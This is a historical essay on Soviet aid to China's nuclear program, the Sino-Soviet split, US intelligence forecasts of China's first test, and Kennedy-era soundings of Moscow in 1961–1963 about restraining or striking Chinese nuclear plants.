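# US–Soviet nonproliferation cooperation, the 1963 soundings on striking China's nuclear program, and joint limits on AI

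## China, the Soviet Union and the United States before the summer of 1963

In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, W. Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The United States tried again in September 1964 through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also without success. No one attacked the plants that made China's first atomic bomb before China exploded it on 16 October 1964.

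Both approaches were soundings, informal inquiries that committed neither government. The United States did not recognize the People's Republic of China and had fought its army in Korea. The Soviet Union was the main US adversary and China's ally under a 1950 treaty. It had also helped build much of the Chinese nuclear industry that Kennedy wanted to stop.

Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban. He was a senior State Department official and had been ambassador there during the Second World War. McGeorge Bundy, national security assistant to Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, handled the question of China's nuclear program at the White House. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, call him the "point man" of the effort against the program, although he later dismissed the episode as mere talk. Dean Rusk was Secretary of State under both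 presidents, and Robert Johnson, a China specialist on Rusk's planning staff, wrote the studies that made the case against a strike.

### Mao's decision and Soviet help

Mao Zedong wanted a nuclear bomb some years before he could do much to get one. In October 1954 he asked Khrushchev for help building one. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that the request surprised Khrushchev, who replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that the money would do more good in the economy, and then offered a small research reactor. Meanwhile, Chinese geologists had made progress in their search for uranium. On 15 January 1955 Mao raised the idea of a weapons program at an enlarged meeting of the party secretariat, which approved it under the code name 02. He told the meeting that China would succeed with Soviet help and could also manage alone.

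China decided to seek the bomb during a crisis in which it had shelled islands off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the United States had responded with nuclear threats. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo, in *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want others to bully it. He argued that the way to get it was to cut military and administrative spending from 30 percent of the state budget to about 20 percent and put the difference into factories. He did not plan to match the superpowers. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) quotes his remark that there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures."

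Soviet nuclear aid to China was nominally peaceful until 1957. Moscow agreed to supply a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, both finished near Beijing in 1958, and Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute in Dubna, outside Moscow. In an agreement of 15 October 1957, Khrushchev's government promised to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell China the equipment for enriching uranium, and help it build missiles.

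Historians still disagree about why Khrushchev agreed. Shen and Xia, working from Chinese and Russian archives, argue that he was returning a political favor, since Mao had promptly backed him after he survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him in June 1957. In *Moscow and Arms Control*, Clemens (1965) had similarly guessed that Khrushchev agreed in exchange for Mao's support for the conference of communist parties held in Moscow in November 1957. Clemens had little more to go on than the accusations that the Chinese and Soviet parties were by then trading in print. He also doubted the date of the pact, because the Chinese scientists whose visit he could trace reached Moscow three days after it. Chinese records have since shown that a different delegation, of more than forty people under Marshal Nie Rongzhen, negotiated the pact.

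Soviet help had limits even at its height. Moscow allowed its weapons experts to lecture only on the 1951 bomb design, each on his own part of it, and Nie complained that China was getting outdated equipment. In August 1958, China again shelled Jinmen (Quemoy), one of the Nationalist islands, without consulting Moscow. The Soviets still felt obliged to publicly offer their ally nuclear protection. During the crisis, an unexploded American Sidewinder missile came down on Chinese territory. Beijing kept the Soviets waiting for months before handing it over, and the heat-seeking sensor was missing.

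According to one Russian account, the model bomb was already in sealed railcars under guard. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it and then found fault with the storeroom. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party's Central Committee approved a letter suspending the delivery. The committee explained that the gift could wreck the test ban talks in Geneva if Western countries learned of it. It added that the matter could wait two years, because China would need at least that long to produce fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb. By this reasoning, Moscow put its dealings with Washington ahead of China's bomb four years before Harriman raised the subject, but it is unclear how far the stated reason was the real one. Shen and Xia give more weight to Khrushchev's anger over Jinmen, and they think he meant the suspension as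 a warning, because other military aid continued for a time. The warning did not work, and by 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home with many of their blueprints.

The Soviet withdrawal hurt the Chinese program. Of thirty nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete that September, and another nine shut down for lack of equipment and materials. But the withdrawal came late, after China had trained people, found ore and half-built its plants. China's leaders gave the first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision a "blunder" because it could no longer stop the program and left Moscow with no leverage over it. When Kennedy later sought Soviet help against the Chinese bomb, Moscow had already used its strongest peaceful means of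 pressure.

### The split

By 1960 China and the Soviet Union were quarreling about much more than a model bomb. They also disagreed about when the Sino-Soviet split, the breakdown of their alliance, had begun. Beijing dated it from the 1956 Soviet party congress, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin. According to Clemens, Moscow first dated it from Chinese ideological attacks in the spring of 1960 and later moved the date back to 1958.

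China and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about war. Khrushchev had concluded that a nuclear war would destroy everybody and that communist states had to coexist with the West. Mao told the Moscow conference of 1957 that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain and the whole world would turn socialist. In 1958 the Soviets proposed a joint long-wave radio station and a joint submarine fleet, and Beijing later complained of "unreasonable demands" that year designed to bring China under Soviet military control.

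The depth of the Sino-Soviet split mattered to Washington because a Soviet leader who still hoped to mend the alliance was unlikely to help attack China. Kennedy raised the problem of a nuclear China with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961 and got nowhere. Burr and Richelson judge that Khrushchev was then far from reconciled to a permanent break, and the Soviet minutes of his meeting with the Chinese deputy premier Chen Yi on 5 July 1961 support them. In the minutes, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), Khrushchev confided that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests in a month and a half or two and would blame "the imperialists," which is notice that an estranged ally would not usually get. Chen Yi promised to keep the secret.

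Two years later, on 14 July 1963, when Harriman was about to begin his talks in Moscow, the Soviet party published a statement declaring that the atomic bomb "does not adhere to the class principle." A month later Beijing responded by revealing the secret agreement of 1957 and accusing Moscow of repudiating it.

### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the lighter of the two forms and the only one that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to 90 percent or more. China used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers. Molecules that contain the lighter atoms get through slightly more often, so the gas grows only a little richer at each stage and the process takes a great many stages.

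The other route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. All four earlier nuclear powers had started with plutonium because a simple bomb needs considerably less of it than of enriched uranium, and because enrichment is laborious.

China prepared for both, at sites that recur throughout the story:

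- Lanzhou, in the northwest, had the gaseous diffusion plant. Construction began in 1958.
- Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, had a fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step towards the gas that Lanzhou needed.
- Jiuquan, in the Gansu desert, was the site of the plutonium reactor, begun in February 1960, and of the workshops for the last stages of making a weapon.
- Lop Nur, in Xinjiang in the far west, was the test site.

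The Soviet withdrawal set back China's plutonium program more than its uranium enrichment. Burr and Richelson report that Moscow had delivered none of the key components for the plutonium complex, whereas Soviet specialists were already installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant when they were ordered to leave. This probably helps explain why the first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, traces the uranium to Lanzhou; American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb.

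An attack on any of these places in 1963 would have been a preventive strike, meaning one intended to stop a country from acquiring a capability. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy who seems about to attack, and the government that orders it can show, or claim to show, missiles being readied or troops massing. The case for bombing China rested instead on a forecast of how it would behave some years later with a weapon it had not yet built. Writers on the period often blur this distinction. Burr, for example, uses "preemptive" in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* for plans that were preventive in this sense.

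### The test ban and the multilateral force

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958, though a treaty would bind only the countries that signed it. Beijing understood that a ban would restrain newcomers more than powers with proven designs, since a country that has never tested cannot be sure that its bomb works. China had publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, as the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes, while advancing its own program. By October 1961 the chief of the Chinese general staff, Luo Ruiqing, was saying that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it of a nuclear arsenal.

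Disagreement over inspection held up the talks. Khrushchev told Chen Yi in 1961 that a ban would give the Western powers monitoring posts on Soviet soil, which they could use to spy. He had therefore tied the ban to general disarmament, which he said the West feared. Soviet policy shifted after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in the summer of 1963 the negotiators avoided the inspection problem by agreeing to a partial ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests. Clemens argues that fear of China pushed Moscow towards such agreements more than loyalty to an ally held it back. However, he had no access to Soviet archives, and in the talk with Chen Yi, concerns about Germany drive Khrushchev's decisions on testing.

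West Germany was the country Moscow least wanted to have the bomb, roughly as China was for Washington. Rusk remarked in late 1963 that the American interest in a formal nonproliferation agreement was 95 percent "because of Communist China." Soviet leaders were more worried about Germany, which had invaded their country in 1941. West Germany had since rearmed and joined NATO, while communist East Germany was losing skilled workers across the border. Khrushchev told Chen Yi that resuming nuclear tests was a way to apply pressure on the German question, and he put the risk of war over Berlin at about five percent.

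The United States responded to West German nuclear ambitions by proposing the multilateral force, or MLF, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that NATO members would run together. West Germans disliked leaving every decision on nuclear weapons in Europe to Washington, and the United States intended a share in the fleet to satisfy them before they thought of building their own bomb. American officials therefore saw the MLF as a way to prevent proliferation. The Soviet Union considered the MLF itself a form of proliferation, because it would give West Germany a part in controlling nuclear missiles, and held that it was incompatible with a nonproliferation treaty.

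In principle, Washington could restrain West Germany in exchange for Moscow restraining China, but Washington had more leverage. West Germany depended on American protection, so Washington could deliver German restraint, or at least drop the MLF. Moscow had given up its hold on the Chinese program in 1960. It could still offer to use force against the program, or to stand aside while the Americans did.

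### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1955 | Mao and other Chinese leaders approve a nuclear weapons program. |
| 15 October 1957 | The Soviet Union promises China a model bomb and enrichment equipment. |
| 20 June 1959 | Moscow suspends delivery of the model bomb. |
| 23 August 1960 | The last Soviet nuclear specialists have left China. |
| June 1961 | Kennedy raises China's program with Khrushchev in Vienna, without result. |
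| July–August 1963 | Harriman sounds out Khrushchev in Moscow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. |
| September 1964 | Washington sounds out Moscow again, through Dobrynin. |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur. |
| 1 July 1968 | The same three powers sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. |
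| March–August 1969 | Soviet and Chinese troops clash on their border, and Mao fears a Soviet nuclear strike (China Books Review). In August a Soviet diplomat asks an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. |

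## What Washington knew and feared about China's program

The United States had to judge when China would have a bomb and what China would do with it. American intelligence agencies put most of their effort into the date. Their forecasts were mostly close, partly by luck, but the last full estimate before the test was wrong. Officials gave less attention to what a Chinese bomb would change, although the case for stopping China depended on it. Kennedy probably never read his government's most thorough answer to that question.

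### Photographs of closed plants

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the United States was mostly guessing about the Chinese program. Agents and intercepted messages had yielded little. China announced nothing about its plants, and people inside the program used code names or dull titles, such as Plant 404 for Jiuquan. As Burr and Richelson note, Lanzhou and Lop Nur were also so far inland that the U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane, had trouble reaching them from its bases.

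Nationalist Chinese pilots began flying U-2s from Taiwan for the CIA in 1961, but they flew infrequently because the flights were dangerous. CORONA, the main American reconnaissance satellite program, had only two successful missions before December 1960 but twenty-four between January 1961 and June 1963. The photographs showed buildings, fences and power lines, but analysts had to infer what went on inside the buildings. A CORONA satellite photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognized it as a future test site.

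US intelligence agencies pooled their judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) also includes a separate Air Force forecast, and Burr later published a draft estimate from December 1962 that the agencies never issued.

| Date of forecast | When China would first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
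| February 1961 (Air Force only) | Possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 if everything went well; probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| December 1962 (draft) | Possibly 1963, more likely some years later |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest; later in 1964 or in 1965 with normal difficulties |
| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 (CIA scientists) | Within six to eight months, possibly at any time |

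China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The Air Force's 1961 forecast was almost three years too early, but its December 1962 forecast came closest. It dissented from the draft estimate that month and argued that China would test in 1963 or 1964.

### The plutonium assumption

All of these forecasts assumed a plutonium bomb, because every earlier nuclear power had started with one. The analysts therefore needed to find a reactor, since its start-up date would determine how soon China could test. According to Robert Johnson's *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), if the reactor began running in early 1962, China could test in early 1964 at the soonest, after about two years of irradiating the fuel and extracting the plutonium.

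In April 1962 the analysts thought China was highly likely to use plutonium, even though they had no evidence that it was building a reactor to produce it. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed Baotou. The site had elaborate security and resembled a French plutonium reactor, and the analysts concluded that it held a small air-cooled reactor and a plant to process the reactor's fuel. George Denney, a State Department intelligence official, told Rusk in May that the find confirmed China could set off a small nuclear explosion by the end of the year. But Baotou had a fuel plant and no reactor. China's plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was years from operating, and American photographs did not reveal it until 1964.

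The analysts made the opposite mistake about Lanzhou. They had photographs of the plant from 1959 and by 1963 knew that it was for gaseous diffusion, but they thought it was too small to reach weapons grade. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president on arms treaties, drew on U-2 photographs for a report dated 10 July 1963 that Harriman was to use in Moscow. Its officials calculated that the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages and believed that weapons grade required 4,000. Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence service on Taiwan thought Lanzhou was already running in 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington believed it.

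The Lanzhou plant produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in mid-January 1964, six months after the report to Harriman. Johnson had written in October 1963 that it would not be in production before 1966, and probably not until 1968 or 1969. In the first half of 1964, he still called it "incomplete and possibly incompleteable."

The estimators hedged in July 1963, warning that China could test at any time if it had a reactor they had not discovered. But Richard Ewing, a State Department official who reviewed the text, wrote that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected China to take longer than their own estimate implied.

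### August to October 1964

In early August 1964, a CORONA satellite photographed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur. In an estimate dated 26 August, US analysts concluded that this was a test site that could be ready in two months, but predicted that China would not test before the end of the year. They believed that China's only source of bomb material was the reactor at Baotou, which had started up too recently to have produced enough for a test. They allowed eighteen to twenty-four months from the reactor's supposed start, which put the first test in mid-1965 at the earliest.

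The analysts knew the two findings were hard to reconcile. They admitted that it made little sense to install delicate instruments at a test site more than a few weeks before a test. They explained the discrepancy by the remoteness of Lop Nur and uneven progress in the Chinese program. They also considered whether China had a hidden plant built with Soviet help or a supply of material from abroad, which Burr and Richelson think could only have meant France. They did not seriously reconsider their view that Lanzhou was behind schedule. A week before they issued the estimate, workers at Jiuquan had assembled the test device, including its core, to check the design.

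Some experts questioned the assumption. Albert and Richard Latter, two prominent nuclear advisers, told Albert Wheelon, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, that the agency's scientific intelligence office was "screwing up" by counting on plutonium. Wheelon took them to see John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would have put up the tower unless they were about to use it. He had also read an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. On 11 September Dobrynin told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of the evidence was against an imminent test, unless China had a reactor they had missed.

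In mid-September, before his analysts had changed their view, McCone told NATO's governing council that China would test within sixty days. The State Department announced on 29 September that an explosion might come soon, after Whiting had indirectly leaked the news to CBS. By 15 October, the day before China tested, the CIA's scientists had withdrawn their August judgment. They now believed that China could test at any time and would probably do so within six to eight months.

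American aircraft flying from Japan collected debris from the test cloud. On 20 October Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet that the bomb appeared, to his agency's surprise, to contain uranium-235. Even then the experts doubted that the Lanzhou plant had run long enough to supply it. On 2 November State Department analysts could find no other plant in China that might have produced the uranium, and they found it hard to imagine the Soviets handing over weapons-grade material. Later that month the Pentagon's intelligence agency concluded that the uranium had come from Lanzhou, and in December a U-2 with an infrared camera confirmed that the plant was working.

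The July 1963 forecast of a first test "later in 1964 or in 1965" proved correct because two errors roughly cancelled out. The analysts had counted plutonium from a nonexistent reactor at Baotou and left out uranium from the plant at Lanzhou. When a photograph gave them better evidence in August 1964, they still relied on their assumption. For anyone planning an attack, the mistake about the plants mattered more than the mistake about the date. Baotou would have looked like the most important site, but bombing it in 1964 would probably not have stopped the first test, because Lanzhou was already producing the uranium.

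### Kennedy's fears

On 10 January 1963, Bundy told McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were the two issues foremost in Kennedy's mind. By Bundy's account, Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable," and that the United States should be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop. The word "intolerable" comes from Bundy, who was himself drawn to using force, but Kennedy's own statements were hardly milder. He told the National Security Council on 22 January that a test ban was mainly meant to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected the Chinese to be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond." On 1 August, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat*, he told reporters that a nuclear China with its present attitudes could create a potentially more dangerous situation than any since the Second World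 War. He said the Russians at least pursued their aims with "some caution."

Kennedy feared China's nuclear program first of all because he thought China's leaders were more reckless than the Soviet Union's. He had some grounds for this view. China had attacked India in 1962, was threatening Taiwan, and had denounced the thaw between Washington and Moscow. Mao also talked calmly about surviving a nuclear war. The Diplomat quotes a 1960 intelligence estimate in which analysts worried that China's "arrogant self-confidence, revolutionary fervor, and distorted view of the world" might lead it to miscalculate risks, especially once it had the bomb.

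Officials also feared for the American position in Asia. A 1961 State Department paper argued that the trouble from a Chinese test would be more political and psychological than military. It predicted that other Asian governments would overestimate Chinese power, and that some would seek accommodation with Beijing and loosen their ties to Washington.

They also feared that other countries would follow China. CIA analysts wrote in early 1961 that once China or Israel had a bomb, other countries might build their own to match a rival's power and prestige, and that even a few more nuclear states would make every crisis more dangerous. India and Japan were the obvious candidates. In September 1961 George McGhee, then head of the State Department's planning staff, proposed encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. Rusk vetoed even a cautious version of the idea,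 which he called "a jungle path from which I see no exit." McGhee's aim was to weaken the propaganda effect of a Chinese test, which suggests that much of the early alarm was about prestige.

### The analysis came late

US officials were already looking for ways to stop China's nuclear program before anyone in the government had fully worked out what a Chinese bomb would change. In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might persuade or coerce China into a test ban. They answered in April with a list of measures that went as far as using a nuclear weapon. Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin in May. Robert Johnson completed his first full study, more than 200 pages long, in June. The shorter version that officials across the government read is dated 15 October, three months after Kennedy had told Harriman to sound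 out Khrushchev.

Washington had earlier studies, but none settled the matter. Those that Burr collected include a 1961 Joint Chiefs paper predicting a more "truculent and militant" China, and 1962 work by the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, whose analysts expected Chinese policy to stay "cautious and rational." General John Cary of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the Pentagon, saw a greater risk that China would escalate a conflict to nuclear war. In October 1962 the CIA began an estimate on the implications of a Chinese bomb, at the State Department's request. By December the draft had a new title, about the weapons program itself, and the intelligence agencies then shelved it to wait for more evidence.

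In July 1963 the intelligence agencies did address China's likely behavior, without much conviction. They forecast no major change in Chinese foreign policy but also a more assertive tone, and thought the Chinese might see the United States as less willing to intervene in Asia. The acting head of State Department intelligence noted in a footnote that these conclusions seemed to contradict each other. The agencies also wrote in the draft that China's leaders would probably react rationally but might strike out on "radical new external courses." Ewing wanted that passage removed because he thought its purpose was to let the agencies claim afterwards that they had given a warning.

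### Robert Johnson's case for caution

Johnson starts from the premise that American nuclear forces could reach all of China, while China would be unable to hit the United States for many years. Even generous assumptions about Chinese progress did not change this much. In *The Communist Chinese Threat*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Keesing (1963) assumed that the program had a good start and suffered no serious setbacks, to examine the worst that China could do without Soviet help. He estimated that China would have a few nuclear-armed medium-range missiles between 1966 and 1968, and no intercontinental ones until some time in the 1970s.

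Johnson then argued that a small arsenal could make its owner more careful. China's bombers and missiles would sit in the open, easy to destroy. Chinese leaders would have to assume that in a serious war the Americans would be tempted to attack those weapons, and the mainland with them, so they would have more reason to avoid one. He cited a RAND calculation that even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, slightly reinforced American forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of what China had left to end the threat to their position there. Johnson therefore thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack. He saw deterring such an attack as their only direct military use.

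He also read China's record differently from Kennedy. He thought Beijing was no more eager than Moscow to invade other countries. Unlike Moscow, Beijing thought that supporting guerrilla wars was unlikely to lead to a nuclear war, and it urged the Soviet Union to be more militant than it risked being itself. Using the bomb would drive China's neighbors together and might lead Japan to rearm seriously.

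Johnson did expect China to use the bomb to frighten its neighbors and turn them against American bases. He thought it might also take somewhat greater risks in small military probes to see whether Washington would back down. He recommended reassuring allies, keeping enough conventional forces in Asia to answer such probes without nuclear weapons, and reacting quietly to the test. He and Kennedy agreed about much of the political damage but disagreed about whether a bomb would make China bolder in war. They also had somewhat different periods in mind, since Kennedy was talking about the 1970s and Johnson called any analysis beyond the next five to ten years "most hazardous."

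Rusk liked the study. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, saw at once that if China was going to stay cautious, there was "less incentive for us" to attack its plants. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, went further in a paper of October 1963, suggesting that a modest Chinese force might be useful because it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States. Johnson weighed an attack directly in a second study, in April 1964.

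Bundy was unpersuaded. In April 1964 he and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much." George Rathjens, of the arms control agency, made a better objection that December. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. If so, China could make an American president hesitate with far fewer weapons than the United States had. Johnson had partly foreseen this. He accepted that a few intercontinental weapons might give China some extra deterrent in disputes that mattered little to Washington, but he doubted that the threat would be believable, since carrying it out would lead to China's destruction as a modern state.

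### After the test

On the day of the test, Beijing promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for their abolition. Such a promise is easy to make, but China's conduct over the following years mostly fitted Johnson's forecast. It did not use the bomb's protection to attack its neighbors, and Burr and Richelson judge the CIA and State Department view of a cautious China far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy. The reason for China's caution is less clear. American power in the Pacific may have restrained it as much as Mao's own thinking did, though Johnson's argument relied on that power too. China did fight Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969. Johnson had expected limited clashes of this sort to continue, but he had not chiefly had in mind clashes with a nuclear superpower.

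The more alarming predictions proved wrong. Nine days before the test, a Pentagon office had forecast that by 1975 China could destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington, and that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Burr notes that China instead built a relatively small missile force, meant only to deter attack. In the spring of 1965 naval intelligence expected Chinese missile submarines within a few years, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. China, which Kennedy had expected to be the great antagonist of the 1970s, had by 1972 become, in The Diplomat's description, a tacit American ally against the Soviet Union.

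China's test raised its prestige, as officials had expected. The test set off no panic in Asia outside Taiwan, and some Asians took pride in it. Rusk was disappointed that other governments did not condemn it more strongly, and American diplomats soon noticed support slipping for their policy of keeping Beijing out of the United Nations.

Johnson had been more specific than most about which countries might follow China. He thought India, Japan and Australia could each build a first device by 1969 or 1970 if they decided to soon. He saw a "significant possibility" of that decision only in India, and called it "most unlikely" in Japan. Within months of the test, according to intelligence reports, the leaders of both India and Japan were considering a weapons program, though public opinion in both countries was against it. Rusk, who had refused in 1961 to help India get a bomb, now encouraged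 secret studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" that India could draw on in a confrontation with China. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and Japan has never built one, which fits Johnson's ranking, but the dates alone do not show how much the Chinese bomb influenced India's decision.

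## The approaches to Moscow, 1961 to 1964

Between June 1961 and September 1964, American officials raised China's nuclear program with the Soviets at least half a dozen times, but they never got a Soviet leader or diplomat to discuss acting against it. By the summer of 1963, some of the Americans were talking among themselves about bombing the Chinese plants, though in the published American accounts of these approaches nobody mentions bombing to a Soviet official.

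### From Vienna to Bundy's lunch with Dobrynin

Kennedy made the first approach at his summit with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. He had begun to wonder whether the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing would let the two superpowers restrain China together. Khrushchev showed no interest. Burr and Richelson cover the exchange in one sentence and do not indicate that Kennedy suggested any particular measure. For most of the next two years, Washington pursued the issue indirectly by proposing a general agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow began to respond favorably in August 1962. Rusk saw China as one target of such an agreement, and so did Beijing, which protested bitterly.

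Harriman proposed a blunter approach when he wrote to Kennedy on 23 January 1963, a day after Kennedy discussed China and the test ban with the National Security Council. He recommended an understanding with Moscow about China and about Germany, whose nuclear prospects alarmed the Soviets. It would rest on a test ban and a nonproliferation agreement. With both in place, Harriman wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development," if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear plants.

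Harriman was advising the president here and put none of this to Moscow. He seems to have believed that the Soviet diplomats he talked to were thinking along the same lines. They may well have hoped to use a test ban against China, but a joint threat of bombing would have gone much further, and Burr and Richelson do not quote any Soviet diplomat suggesting one. Harriman also wrote of threatening the plants rather than attacking them, and a threat from both superpowers might have worked without an attack if Mao had believed it.

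In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave civilian officials a practical reason to approach Moscow. When they sent Nitze their list of ways to coerce China, they warned that an American attack without Soviet approval could lead to retaliation and a wider war. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated in air strikes on the nuclear plants, but they doubted that the Soviets would do so.

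Bundy raised the Chinese program with Dobrynin anyway, over lunch on 17 May, and proposed a "private and serious exchange of views." Dobrynin complained that the multilateral force made it no easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy argued that the force would bind West Germany to NATO and so discourage adventures by Bonn, but Dobrynin still would not talk about China. Burr and Richelson think Bundy may have been the first senior American to broach the subject directly with the Soviets, although by their own account Kennedy had at least mentioned it in Vienna. They do not say whether Kennedy told Bundy to raise it, but Bundy was already passing Kennedy's instructions on China to the CIA, so he was probably not acting on a whim.

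### Preparing Harriman's mission

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive a senior American envoy to discuss a test ban. Arthur Barber, an assistant to Nitze at the Pentagon, wanted the envoy to discuss nonproliferation too, with China as the central problem. His paper "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" (CHICOM was official shorthand for Chinese Communist) outlined a US–Soviet effort that would start with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and could end with joint air strikes on a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. He believed the Soviets would agree only if Washington dropped or substantially changed the multilateral force.

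Barber's paper is the clearest evidence that someone preparing for the Moscow talks was considering joint bombing. It is weaker evidence of Kennedy's own views. Burr and Richelson connect him with Barber's idea of sacrificing the multilateral force, but they do not show that he endorsed the air strikes.

Kennedy heard bombing mentioned at a White House meeting on 21 June, when he asked how to handle China in the Moscow talks. William C. Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that if the United States could get together with the Soviets, the Chinese could be dealt with, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities." Glenn Seaborg recorded the remark in his diary, and the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces the entry. Apparently at the same meeting, Kennedy raised the possibility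 of giving up the multilateral force, and Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

At the end of June the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Kennedy that they and the Russians send China a joint note. Kennedy agreed that they needed some way to restrain the Chinese, because he expected to have to resume American tests once China tested. The two men also talked about "methods" of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the minutes do not describe these methods.

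Not everyone who briefed Harriman was alarmed. On 2 July Walt Rostow, head of the State Department's planning staff and Robert Johnson's superior, gave him a summary of Johnson's argument that a small nuclear force would not embolden China.

Harriman stopped in London on his way to Moscow. According to Harriman (1963), *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Macmillan agreed on 12 July that "Red China" was so sensitive that Harriman should raise it with Khrushchev alone. This excluded Lord Hailsham, the British minister who was to negotiate beside Harriman.

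### Harriman and Khrushchev, July 1963

Three days later, on the afternoon of 15 July, Harriman raised it in front of everyone at a meeting in Khrushchev's Kremlin office. At least fifteen people were there, including Khrushchev, Hailsham, the Soviet foreign minister Gromyko, and ambassadors, advisers and interpreters. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* describes the meeting in twenty pages, which the State Department has since published with *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its official series of diplomatic documents.

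The group was discussing whether France had to join the test ban when Harriman said other countries might pose a proliferation problem too. He asked what Khrushchev could tell him about China. Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where China was. He suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa.

Harriman tried again near the end. He said he wanted to exchange views before he went home on what would happen when China exploded its bomb, though he did not expect to settle the matter. Khrushchev did not think it useful to discuss what might happen somewhere. He said that a Chinese explosion would not change the balance of forces. He added that setting off a bomb was not the same as producing weapons, as France and Britain had learned, and that "so far" only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate them.

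When Harriman pointed to the alarm in Soviet newspapers about Chinese views on nuclear war, Khrushchev admitted that the two parties disagreed. He said their Chinese friends would surely come to see the Soviet position as more realistic. Harriman answered that if Chinese views worried the Soviets, they could not object if the Americans were even more worried. They then discussed what Stalin and Mao had thought of each other. Khrushchev joked that Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party, since people could say that a capitalist supported his views.

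Khrushchev had used much the same argument four years earlier. In September 1959 he told Henry Cabot Lodge, his escort on a visit to the United States, that one nuclear bomb did not make a great power. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, noticed the resemblance in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963), a memorandum he wrote for Rusk that September.

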